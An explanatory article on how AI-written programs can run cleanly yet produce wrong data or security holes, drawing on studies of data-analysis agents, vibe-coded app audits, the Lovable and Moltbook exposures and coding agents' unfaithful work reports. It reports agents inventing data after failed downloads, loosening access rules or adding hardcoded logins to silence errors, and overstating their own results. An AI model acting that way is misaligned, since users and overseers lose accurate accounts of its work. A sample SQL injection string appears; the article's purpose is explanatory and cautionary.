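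Honest mistakes probably leave non-programmers with many more faults than deliberate shortcuts do. They were far more common than shortcuts on EvilGenie's fair puzzles, and SpecBench's agents rarely cheated outright. But the faults in a special-cased program are more likely to survive the user's check, because the program works on the example the user tries. An honest mistake can turn up anywhere, including in that example.

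## How can a program run cleanly and produce wrong data?

A program stops with an error message when it reaches an instruction that the computer can't carry out, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. The computer can add the same donation to a total twice, so no message appears even though the total is wrong. The acceptance loop ends with the user concluding that the program is correct because it runs without error and its output looks sensible. Peng (2026) warns data analysts against drawing the same conclusion about an analysis in *Beyond Reproducible Research*.

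Most of the research on these errors concerns data analysis, in which an agent answers a question from existing files. But a donation tracker also combines lists, fills in missing values and calculates totals, so it can have the same errors.

### Joins that repeat or drop rows

A join combines two tables by matching a column they share. Suppose the volunteer asks for a mailing list that also shows the total donated. The agent joins the donations to the charity's address book by name, keeps the rows that match, and adds up the amounts.

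| Donor | Donation | Addresses on file | Rows after the join | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £50 | 2 | 2 | £100 |
| Ben | £20 | 1 | 1 | £20 |
| Cara | £30 | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| **Total** | **£100** | **3** | **3** | **£120** |

The program counts Ana twice because the address book has both her home and her work address, and it drops Cara because the book has no address for her. The result has three rows, the same as the number of donations, but the total is £20 too high. If Cara had given £50, the two errors would have cancelled out in the total, but she still wouldn't have received a letter.

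Practice data tends to hide this kind of error. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) describes a company that keeps revenue in one table, with a row for each customer, day and sales channel, and units sold in another, with a row for each customer, day and product. A query that joins the tables by customer and day pairs every channel with every product. If a customer buys three products through two channels in one day, the query triples the revenue and doubles the units. If the customer buys one product through one channel, both figures are correct. The paper proposes a design method as a remedy, which Karayannidis is still evaluating.

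In an example from Peng, one table has three years of figures for "US" and the other has three years for "USA", so the rows don't match. A join that keeps only matching rows returns nothing. One that keeps everything returns six half-empty rows, and one that keeps all of the first table returns three rows with no values from the second. None of these produces an error or a warning. A user would probably notice an empty report, but if only one country in 50 were spelled differently in the two tables, the report would look complete and its total would be slightly too low.

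### Missing values treated as real ones

Data files often mark a missing value with an ordinary number, such as the −99 in another of Peng's examples. Unless the code treats that number as missing, the program will calculate with it. For example, if a list contains donations of £20 and £40 and an unrecorded one entered as −99, the program will give a total of −£39, although the recorded donations add up to £60.

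| How the program stores the missing amount | Average donation |
|---|---|
| As missing | £30 |
| As 0 | £20 |
| As −99 | −£13 |

Anyone would notice a negative average donation, but £20 looks just as plausible as £30.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this kind from a test of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The models had to prepare data from Next Steps, a study that has followed a group of young people in England from age 14 to 32. The 20 tasks required 102 variables in total. An agent wrote and ran code for each task, and the team compared the resulting data with a version that experienced researchers had prepared and checked.

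One model produced nothing valid. Among the others, the share of variables created ranged from 95.4% for Ministral 3 14B to 99.7% for Gemma 4 31B, so someone who checked only that the requested columns existed would have seen little difference between those two. But 86% of Gemma's variables matched the reference closely enough to count as correct, compared with 55% of Ministral's.

Nixon and colleagues tested whether such errors matter by using the data in six simple regressions, each estimating how much an outcome differs between two groups. Gemma's data reproduced all six reference results. Ministral's code had labelled a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. The estimated income gap between White and Black African participants rose from £54 to £165, and the gap between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else changed sign, from −£39 to £11. The £11 is too uncertain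 to distinguish from zero, so a researcher might have concluded that early work made no clear difference, although it did in the correct data. Ministral's code had run without warnings, and its variables looked well formed. The errors were revealed only by a cell-by-cell comparison with the reference data, which a non-programmer would not have.

Missing values caused much of the disagreement. Leaving them out of the comparison raised Gemma's share of correct variables from 86% to 94%.

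The instructions in the main test spelled out the logic for each variable, which few non-programmers would do. When the instructions named only the variables and their categories, the best model got 63% right. Some of the drop may come from reasonable choices that these shorter instructions left open, but a user who can't read code wouldn't know which choices the model had made. All these models are small enough to run on a good personal computer, and the leading commercial models would probably make fewer mistakes.

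### Failures that the program hides

When a step fails, a program normally raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some other part of the code catches it. Catching an exception is good practice if the program then tries again or tells the user what went wrong. This version of the donation tracker does neither:

```python
def save_donation(donation):
    try:
        database.insert(donation)
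    except Exception:
        log("save failed")
    return "Donation saved"
```

If the database is unavailable, the volunteer's colleague still sees "Donation saved" and closes the page, and the donation is lost. The program writes a note in its log, but she is unlikely to know the log exists. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a very similar example and calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", meaning that a program accurately shows whether it succeeded.

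A program can also make up the data it failed to get:

```python
try:
    temperatures = download_temperatures(city)
except Exception:
    temperatures = random_values(average=15, spread=5)
```

A chart of these numbers would look like a chart of real weather data. This example is invented, but Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, report that their own climate-research agents did the same thing. When a download failed, the agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. In another session, an archive required a payment that the agent couldn't make, so it invented the data. A person noticed this when reading the final answer. The team's software now blocks code that puts random numbers in place of results, and has already done so in some cases.

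These cases come from a catalogue of 28 incidents in four systems that the researchers' group had built. The researchers included only incidents they could document, and they warn readers not to infer rates from them. The catalogue does show how long specialists can miss such errors. One system, which answers questions about local climate, looked up wildlife with latitude and longitude in the wrong order for more than two years. When the species list for an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, the language model wrote that the fish was a sign that the sea was nearby. Such answers repeatedly passed casual review.

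An agent can also introduce a meaningless substitute while repairing a visible failure. In a small test that IEEE Spectrum published in January 2026, Jamie Twiss gave AI models a program that asked for a column its data did not contain. A newer model used the row number instead, so the program ran but its result meant nothing. In an invented version, the charity wants to charge members £5 for each year since they joined, but its table doesn't say when anyone joined:

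```python
members["fee"] = members["years_since_joining"] * 5    # stops with an error

members["fee"] = members.index * 5                     # runs: 0, 5, 10, ...
```

The second line sets each person's fee by their place in the list. No change to the code could have produced the right fees, so the agent should have told the user that the column was missing. A user in the acceptance loop would have pasted in the error message, seen the error disappear and found a believable fee next to every name. Twiss is one practitioner and the test was small, so the result shows that a model can do this, but not how often it happens or whether newer models are generally worse.

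*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) studied missing information under more controlled conditions. In some tasks, the correct code depended on a random value stored in a separate file, which the researchers could withhold. Agents often created the missing file or guessed the value, although a guess at a random value is almost certain to be wrong. Depending on the model, agents instead reported that they were stuck in anywhere from none to all of the trials. This suggests that agents don't have to fill gaps with guesses, and that a user's choice of model could matter a lot.

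Sometimes an agent sees no error message because the data source treats a failed request as a successful one. For example, an online data service may return zero rows when a search uses a word that isn't in its list of categories. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 sessions in which an agent's search ended this way. In 41% of them, the agent wrongly told the user there was nothing to find, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. In another 12%, it gave a figure that had not come from the service.

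The agents tried a different search term in only 11 of the 94 sessions, and none of these attempts found the data. After "information security" failed, for instance, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" or "infosec", none of which the service recognised. These agents were answering questions directly, but if an agent wrote the same unrecognised term into a program, the program would find nothing every time it ran.

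### Does AI-written code hide failures more often?

People also write code that hides failures, and AI models learned to program largely from people's code. Parris argues that training models on human ratings has made the problem worse. Raters can easily see a crash and mark it down, but they may not notice a wrong result, so the training could teach a model to keep programs running even when their results are wrong. Parris calls this the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis".

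To look for the pattern, Parris built AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit), a scanner that applies fixed rules to code. Its 15 checks cover problems such as code that catches every exception and carries on, or that reports success after a failure. Two need a human reviewer. In the main comparison, Parris scanned 955 files from changes labelled as the work of AI agents in public projects, and 955 from changes with no sign of AI involvement. Parris matched the two groups by programming language and file size, and took no more than four human-written files from any one project.

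| High-severity findings per file | AI-attributed | Human |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| **All files** | **0.435** | **0.242** |

The AI-attributed files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings, and more in every language. The difference is substantial, but a finding is only a match with a suspicious pattern. Parris acknowledges that some of these patterns are harmless in context. Ignoring a failure to load a decorative image, for example, is correct behavior. The scanner also assigns severity by rule of thumb, without accounting for the program's purpose.

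A few files can also heavily affect per-file averages. In a smaller pilot with 300 files in each group, human-written TypeScript averaged twice as many findings per file as AI-attributed TypeScript, but a single human-written file produced 22 of the 32 findings. Without that file, the comparison reversed. The main comparison is more trustworthy because it drew on 279 human projects, up from 21 in the pilot.

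Even if the difference is real, comparing files can't establish its cause. Parris did not match the groups by purpose, so they may contain different kinds of software. People may use agents more for code that connects to databases and online services, which has more failures to catch than code that does arithmetic. They may also ask agents for programs that never crash.

The results for individual checks only partly fit the hypothesis that the models had learned to hide failures. As expected, the scanner flagged exception handling more often in the AI-attributed files (263 times) than in the human-written ones (185 times). But a model that had learned to hide failures would also use more fallbacks and present poor results with too much confidence, and the two groups were almost equal on both of those checks. The human-written files did worse on the check for unsupervised background tasks.

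The proposed mechanism also works only when the person or test that scores the code can't tell a wrong result from a right one. If a test compares the output with the correct answer, hiding a failure doesn't raise the score. The hypothesis is therefore plausible when people or AI models judge code at a glance, but less so when training uses thorough tests. Parris suggests giving a model the same programming tasks before and after training on human feedback. If the trained version hid more failures, that would be much stronger evidence than any comparison of files from different projects.

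Parris also compared the scanner with an AI reviewer, MiniMax-M2, to see whether a model would overlook the same patterns when checking code. The reviewer examined parts of a system in which Parris had first noticed the problem. The paper's headline figure is 44 scanner findings for every one from the reviewer, but that ratio matches only one folder, where the counts were 222 and 5. On larger amounts of code, the reviewer may not have seen everything because its input had been cut short.

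Three single files give a fairer comparison, since the reviewer saw each of them whole. The scanner failed these files on 22 checks, and the reviewer passed 17 of those. Parris reads this as the AI suppressing evidence of failure, but the reviewer may have correctly passed harmless code that the scanner's fixed rules flagged. An expert would have to judge the disputed findings to settle which explanation is correct. Until then, the result is a reason for a non-programmer to be careful about asking one AI to approve another's code, though it comes from one model and one system.

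### How often does a failed analysis look normal?

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, on 1,054 data analysis tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting any failure.

The 69.8% is a share of failed runs, and the 405 silent errors are 38% of all the tasks. A user can't tell which runs have failed, so the more useful figure may be that 42% of the results DS-STAR delivered were silent errors. That could be too low, because the audit left out any answer that had earned partial credit.

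Some of the errors were in joins. In one task, DS-STAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify which rows to match. The program paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, a join silently dropped a whole year of data.

As a remedy, Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that runs the agent's work and checks each step against the data. It first looks through the files and records what they contain and how much of each it has read. The agent then has to specify which tables each step uses, so RADAR can compare the step with those records before or after running it. For instance, it would reject the join of the two rankings until the agent specified how to pair the rows.

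To avoid false alarms, RADAR takes into account how much of the data it has read. If the agent searches for "United States" and the complete list of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the search and shows the agent the list. If RADAR has read only part of the list, it allows the search, because "United States" might appear in the rest. When a search finds nothing, RADAR points out possible reasons but leaves the decision to the agent, since an empty result can be correct.

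| Outcome on 1,054 tasks | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |

RADAR reduced silent errors by 29% while delivering a result more often, so the drop didn't come from refusing to answer. Both main parts of the system helped. There were 377 silent errors without the checks and 409 without the initial look at the data.

RADAR reduced mistakes in transforming data, which include bad joins, from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%. It reduced mistakes in choosing data, such as using the wrong file or the wrong group of records, only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This difference makes sense because software can detect that a join has no matching rule but can't determine which records the user meant. A non-programmer may know that better than anyone, but she can catch the mistake only if the program shows her which records it used. Virk and Liu found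 that people looking for flaws in an analysis often missed omissions, so a plain statement such as "this total includes all years" would probably help more than a general request to check the results.

The audit of silent errors used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, on tasks that were often hard. Some required the agent to find the right files among many from fields such as archaeology and astronomy. The volunteer's yearly total is a far simpler task, so the audit's error rates don't carry over to her. RADAR's benefit may carry over better, since it also raised scores on one of the benchmarks when the researchers switched to GPT-5.6 Luna. But RADAR is a tool for people who build agents, so a non-programmer would benefit only if her agent already had such checks.

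### Wrong answers and damaged records

A wrong answer on screen doesn't damage the stored data. The volunteer's tracker wrongly adds up donations from every year, but each donation is still recorded with its date, so correcting the formula will correct the total. The comma error is worse because when a colleague types "1,250", the program stores 1, and the database has no record of the real amount.

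Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers rather than damaged data. In the tests by Yan and colleagues and by Nixon and colleagues, the agents' source files stayed intact, and the searches in *SilentProbe* only read data. AIRA's patterns could lead to either problem, but Parris scanned the code without running it, so the study has no records to inspect.

In a few cases in the earth-science catalogue, a program stored wrong data and used it again. One system labelled its copies of downloaded weather records by variable, year and place, but not by month. It later used a file covering June to August to answer a request for the whole year, and an analysis used that incomplete record as the standard for comparing several climate models. Another tool accepted a request for a period that had not yet ended, received only the data that existed, and saved it as if it covered the full period. Every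 later request for that period got the incomplete file. Someone who discovered these problems could delete the copies and download the data again, but a charity couldn't do that with its donation records.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured lasting damage more directly in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 AI models real documents from 52 fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out, so any difference from the original was damage. In one pair, a model split a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in order of date. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, with each part of a document weighted by its importance.

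After the first two edits, the same three models still scored between 94% and 97%, so someone who checked the document early and then trusted the AI would have missed most of the damage. The errors were severe but few, so they are also hard to find by sampling. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for editing files and running code did slightly worse than without them, although the set-up was basic and newer agents may use tools better.

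These results apply to a non-programmer who asks an AI to reorganise her spreadsheet directly, but much less to a program she has accepted. The models in the experiment usually rewrote the documents directly, and could make a new mistake each time. A finished program follows the same instructions on every run, so it repeats an error for every record that meets the same conditions. Models also handled code far better than most other documents, and 17 of the 19 preserved Python files almost perfectly. So an agent may edit a program many times without corrupting the code, even though the program damages the data.

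None of these studies measures how often programs accepted by non-programmers damage stored records. Fixing the program does not by itself restore those records. If the volunteer discovers the comma error in December, the agent can fix it in a minute, but a donation stored as 1 could have been £1,250 or £1,900. The stored data doesn't show which, so the volunteer would need another record of the amount, such as an entry in the notebook.

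## Which security holes leave an application working?

The volunteer can catch a wrong total in the donation tracker by checking her notebook, but her own visits won't reveal a security hole like the open donor list, because she is allowed in. The fault appears only when someone who isn't allowed in requests the records and gets them.

Three kinds of hole are especially common in vibe-coded applications. The first, broken access control, means that the program doesn't check whether a person may see or change something. Suppose the tracker gives every thank-you letter a number and shows the letter at an address that ends in that number:

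```python
def show_letter(user, number):
    return letters[number]     # never checks whether this user may read it
```

The volunteer follows the links on her own page and gets letters she is entitled to read. A donor with a link to letter 17 can change the 17 to 18 and read somebody else's.

Injection means that the program treats text from outside as part of a command. A search box might build its database query by pasting in whatever name the user types:

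```python
query = "SELECT * FROM donations WHERE donor = '" + name + "'"
```

If the volunteer searches for Ana, the query returns Ana's donations. If an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes a condition that is true for every row, so the search returns every donation. Injection can also happen in a web page. If the donor list displays names without first making them harmless, a small program entered as a name will run in the browser of everyone who opens the list. Ordinary use occasionally exposes an injection hole. For example, a search for O'Brien would produce an error message because the apostrophe also ends the name early. But if the volunteer pastes that message to the agent, the agent might only hide the message without fixing the hole.

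An authentication failure means the program doesn't properly establish who someone is. One live application looked up the email address a person typed and logged them in without checking the password. According to a comment in the code, the password check would be added later. The owner would have got in with the right password, as expected, and would have discovered the fault only by typing a wrong one.

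### An audit of 200 live applications

That login page comes from the audit by Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They started with 74,800 GitHub projects with traces of either Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from prompts. They dropped projects that were very small, very large or barely documented. Of the rest, they kept those in which an AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. This left 9,041 applications. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. They audited a random 200 of the 984.

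Two AI agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, read the code of every application and produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed faults that the AI had not introduced, 2,125 remained. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each fault and tried to build a harmless test of it against the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each remaining fault and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

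Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the average was about six. The reviewers rated 18.5% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47.3% high severity. The table shows the five most common kinds.

| Kind of vulnerability | Number found | Share of applications with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failure | 176 | 51.5% |
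| Weak or missing encryption | 112 | 36.5% |
| Insecure settings | 108 | 36.5% |

More than three quarters of the access control faults were in code that runs on the server, which the owner never sees in her browser.

The counts look fairly reliable. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing it had missed. But the 91% includes applications with one minor fault as well as those with a dozen serious ones, so the 64% with broken access control may be more informative. The audit also had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show that the AI did worse than human programmers would have.

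Deng and colleagues selected applications by how much of the code an AI had written, regardless of their makers' skill. Some makers were probably experienced programmers, since Claude Code began as a command-line tool and all the projects were on GitHub. The sample omits non-programmers who never published their code there. The share of applications with vulnerabilities was similarly high for Claude Code and Lovable projects, although the two tools probably attract different people. Skill might therefore make little difference once an AI writes nearly all the code, but the 90% rule excluded projects that a programmer had substantially rewritten by hand, where skill would probably help most.

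The volunteer's tracker probably has fewer vulnerabilities than most of these applications because it is small. The 15 audited applications with at most 5,000 lines of code averaged about two vulnerabilities each, compared with more than 12 for those over 20,000 lines. However, the small applications had more vulnerabilities per line.

### Eight causes

Two of the researchers also read the code, its comments and its change history to work out how each vulnerability had arisen. They arrived at eight causes.

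| Cause | Example | Number | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | A page displays text from outside without making it harmless | 658 | 58% |
| Design made for a demo | "Encryption" that anyone can reverse | 174 | 79% |
| Protection added in only some places | New pages check for a key, but 11 older request handlers don't | 110 | 66% |
| Fix that weakens a protection | A way around a login that was causing errors | 100 | 77% |
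| Step left to the user | The owner publishes backup files containing users' details | 72 | 67% |
| Forgotten task | The missing password check | 50 | 90% |
| Invented technical detail | A call to an encryption function that doesn't exist | 13 | 62% |
| Insecure instruction | A project guide that asks for a secret key to be hidden with a simple letter-shifting cipher | 9 | 100% |

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from breaking a rule that the researchers believe the user had never stated, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form or checking permissions on the server. Experienced programmers usually know these rules, but a non-programmer who has never heard of them can't ask the AI to follow them.

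The 658 may be too high, however, because the researchers analysed the finished projects and not the conversations that produced them. They say they could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. If a user gave such an instruction only in a chat, the resulting hole would probably have looked like the result of an unstated rule. The same applies to other causes that leave little evidence.

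In the demo designs, the agent had built something insecure on purpose, because it was quick and looked right. One application stored the keys to users' accounts on another service in the browser, after "encrypting" them with Base64, which only rewrites data in a different set of characters and can be reversed by anyone without a password. A comment in the code said that this was for a quick demo, but the application had gone live. A programmer who read the comment would have known to replace the code before release, but someone who can't read code may not be able to tell a demo from a finished product.

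The invented encryption function should have caused a visible failure, but the surrounding code caught the error and kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Deng and colleagues suggest that such inventions are rare in their data because most break something, so people notice and have them corrected. The remaining 13 survived because the application kept running.

### When the error message is the protection

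The 100 fixes that weakened a protection are the most direct evidence that the acceptance loop can create security holes as well as miss them. In one project, the agent got around an error in the login service by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. Anyone who read them could also log in.

Many vibe-coded applications keep their data in Supabase, an online database service that the visitor's browser can contact directly. Rules known as row-level security then decide which rows each person may read or change. In an invented example, the donation tracker works this way, and a new colleague gets an error message when he tries to enter a donation, because he isn't on the list of team members. The volunteer pastes the message to the agent, which replaces the rule:

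```sql
-- before: only people on the team list have access
create policy "team" on donations for all
  using (auth.uid() in (select user_id from team));

-- after: everyone has access
create policy "team" on donations for all
  using (true);
```

The right repair was to add him to the list. Either repair removes the error and lets him enter donations, so the volunteer can't tell them apart.

A non-programmer who reports problems to the agent will ask it to loosen access rules again and again but almost never to tighten one. People complain when a rule locks them out of something they should have access to, but nobody on the team has a problem when a rule is too loose. Over many rounds, the protections can gradually weaken even if each request was reasonable.

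Deng and colleagues attribute only 8% of the vulnerabilities to such fixes, but 77% of these were of critical or high severity. The true share could be larger, since the researchers had to identify weakened protections from the change history. When they replayed some of the original tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short prompt, the agent reintroduced this type of hole in 13 of 27 runs.

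Working in rounds can also lead the agent to add a protection in only some places. If the volunteer asks for a login after the donor list exists, the agent may protect the new pages and leave the old list open. She will test the login, see that it works, and probably conclude that it protects the whole application. Together, these two causes account for 18% of the confirmed vulnerabilities.

### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

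*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents write features that work but are insecure. An audit of finished applications can't show this, because nobody knows how many features the agent wrote safely. The paper uses SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks first published in December 2025. Each task comes from an open-source Python project in which a human programmer wrote a feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then ran two sets of held-out tests, one to check whether the feature worked and the other to check for the original vulnerability.

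The table shows the results for one agent program, SWE-agent, with four different models.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 64% |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote working features twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those features were about as likely to be insecure. So a stronger model can produce more programs that a user would accept, even if those programs are no safer. On tasks that both models solved, Gemini 3 Pro did somewhat better on security with SWE-agent, but not with the other two agent programs in the study.

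One task was to write the function that checks a password in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent's version returned an answer immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version runs a dummy check so that every answer takes about the same time. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. No one would notice this flaw by logging in, and even a programmer reading the code could easily mistake the early return for a sensible shortcut.

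The agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When the researchers also told SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The models all date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. The researchers chose only tasks that a human programmer had got wrong, so the results apply to features with a known pitfall, not to features in general, and they don't show that agents are worse than people.

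In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent programs on 150 tasks, each of which required writing a secure version of insecure code or repairing a known vulnerability. In 170 of the 1,030 usable attempts, the code passed the available functional checks but was still insecure. They call these "silent failures", which are silent errors in the sense used here.

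In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. One task, for example, was to repair a program that inserted outside text into a command for the computer to run. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous step in place. The tests used only harmless text, so they passed. In 52 cases, the repair introduced a new vulnerability, and in the other 36, the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around. A weak defence can be especially misleading because someone who checks whether the problem was fixed will find code that appears to fix it.

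All seven programs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents fail. Bai and colleagues also chose tasks to find as many different kinds of failure as possible, not to estimate a representative failure rate. They reviewed only code flagged by an automatic scanner or a rule-of-thumb risk score, so they would have missed vulnerabilities that neither detected. The study is more useful as a catalogue of ways a security repair can look successful.

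### Why the percentages can't be compared

These studies produced rates of 91%, 79% and 17%, but the differences are almost no guide to which agents are safer. The 91% is the share of whole applications with at least one vulnerability of any kind. Small chances of error add up across an application's features, as they do across the formulas behind a spreadsheet total. If each feature had an independent 10% chance of containing a hole, 91% of applications with 23 features would have at least one.

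Zhao and colleagues' 79% is a share of working solutions, each tested for a particular vulnerability in a feature chosen because a person had once got it wrong. The 17% is a share of all attempts, including those that didn't work. If Zhao and colleagues had counted the same way, their figure would have been 45%, because 43% of the solutions didn't work. The studies also used different models and different ways of finding vulnerabilities.

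The volunteer needs to know how many working programs are insecure when people make ordinary requests, but none of these studies measured that.

### Lovable's open databases

In March 2025, Matt Palmer noticed that he could get the entire user table of Linkable, a site built with Lovable, by editing the request his browser sent. Linkable turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites, and the table contained about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so he had a commercial interest in the finding, but the problem was real. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Linkable's Supabase database had no row-level security rules. The key that browsers use to access a Supabase database is public by design, so without those rules anyone can use it to read the data.

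The next day, Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 (about 10%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which are passwords that let one program use another service at the owner's expense. The scan covered only home pages, so it could have missed data behind a login. The showcase also presumably featured some of the platform's better projects, so the scan can't give a rate for all of Lovable's applications.

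In April, Lovable added a security scanner. Palmer found that it checked only whether an application had a row-level security rule, not whether the rule was right, so a rule that let everyone in would have passed. When he returned to Linkable in May, it had rules for logged-in users, but he could get around them by removing the part of the request that identified him. He could then also write to the database, and added a record for himself marked "paid" without paying.

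The flaw now has an official entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), which notes that Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable's position is hard to reconcile with its marketing. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company had told users it would help keep their applications secure even if they knew nothing about security. Lovable also recommended a human security review for sensitive data.

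Lovable is aimed at people without technical training, but nobody has established who made the 170 applications. Linkable, the best-documented case, is not an example of a non-programmer working alone, because by May a Lovable employee was maintaining it. Someone with professional help available had therefore overlooked the same kind of fault.

In April 2025, another engineer posted that he had extracted personal debts, home addresses and API keys from several sites in 47 minutes. He did it to expose the problem, and neither Palmer nor Albergotti reports that criminals used the flaw. Albergotti also quotes a vibe coder who described himself as not technical and wrote that he was under attack, but doesn't say which platform he had used or what the attackers exploited.

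The problem persists. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by the security company Crissy Field and the German newspaper Handelsblatt. They searched web archives from December 2025 to September 2026 and found 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, 24,664 of which sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in. This is not necessarily a fault, since a shop has to show its products to everyone. More worryingly, the entries from 7,403 projects included email addresses. Some of these may have been public contact details, but the study also found more than 200,000 openly readable chat messages.

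### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous within days of its launch in January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The security company Wiz browsed the site as an ordinary visitor would and found within minutes that anyone could read and change its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the cause was again a Supabase database without row-level security.

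Moltbook's database held about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations, and API keys for 1.5 million agents. An attacker could have used the API keys to post as any of those agents. Some of the conversations contained keys to other companies' services, so the hole also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk. Meanwhile, the site worked well enough for its growth to make headlines.

*Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Schlicht's career in technology back to 2007, including several years at the video company Ustream. In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, Schlicht said he had worked on the product side and now vibe codes every day. Neither account covers whether he could have reviewed the code himself. Moltbook is therefore good evidence of what can happen when nobody reads the code, but not of what non-programmers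 in particular overlook.

The repair took four rounds in about three hours, with Wiz testing the site along the way. The first fix protected the tables of agents and their owners, and the second protected private messages. Wiz then found that it could still edit other people's posts, and after the third fix it found another exposed table with more than 29,000 email addresses. Here an expert did the checking that a non-programmer would normally do when accepting AI-written code. Someone who only used the site would have had no reason to ask for even the first fix.

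Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and does not report that anyone misused the hole. But at least one other researcher had found it independently, so others could have found it too. Copying a database leaves the original intact, so the site would have looked the same to its owner afterwards.

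## Can the agent's own tests and reports replace an expert's review?

Moltbook had security researchers to test its fixes, but most non-programmers have only the agent. The agent's tests and its report of what it did are often their only evidence beyond what appears on the screen.

### What agents' reports get wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports from real developer sessions in SWE-chat with records of the commands the agents ran and the results they got. They call a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about what the agent did or achieved.

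To find cases, they started from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Tang and colleagues had an AI model search 20,574 developer sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such episodes, and in 23% of them the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

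Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of these annotations and kept the cases in which the agent admitted the problem when the user challenged it. An agent might admit to an error just to agree with the user, so they also checked each claim against the records. They could classify 339 claims, some of which fit more than one category.

| What the report did | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 69% | "All changes are in place", though some boxes on the page still worked the old way |
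| Misreported an action, a number or a check | 13% | Four items added to a list of six made "14" |
| Gave a wrong or unsupported technical explanation | 12% | Blamed one audio component for silence without ruling out the others |
| Credited work or evidence to the wrong thing | 8% | Called a new version "healthy" when the old one was still running |

When agents overstated their results, they had often done real work. In one session, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist, but the user got the same errors after restarting the program. The new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

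These cases all began with a complaint, so they can't be used to estimate how common unfaithful reports are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues checked the claims in a sample of 435 other reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%) and three or more in 57. The developers had agreed to publish their logs and may not be typical, so 37% is a rough guide to what a non-programmer would get.

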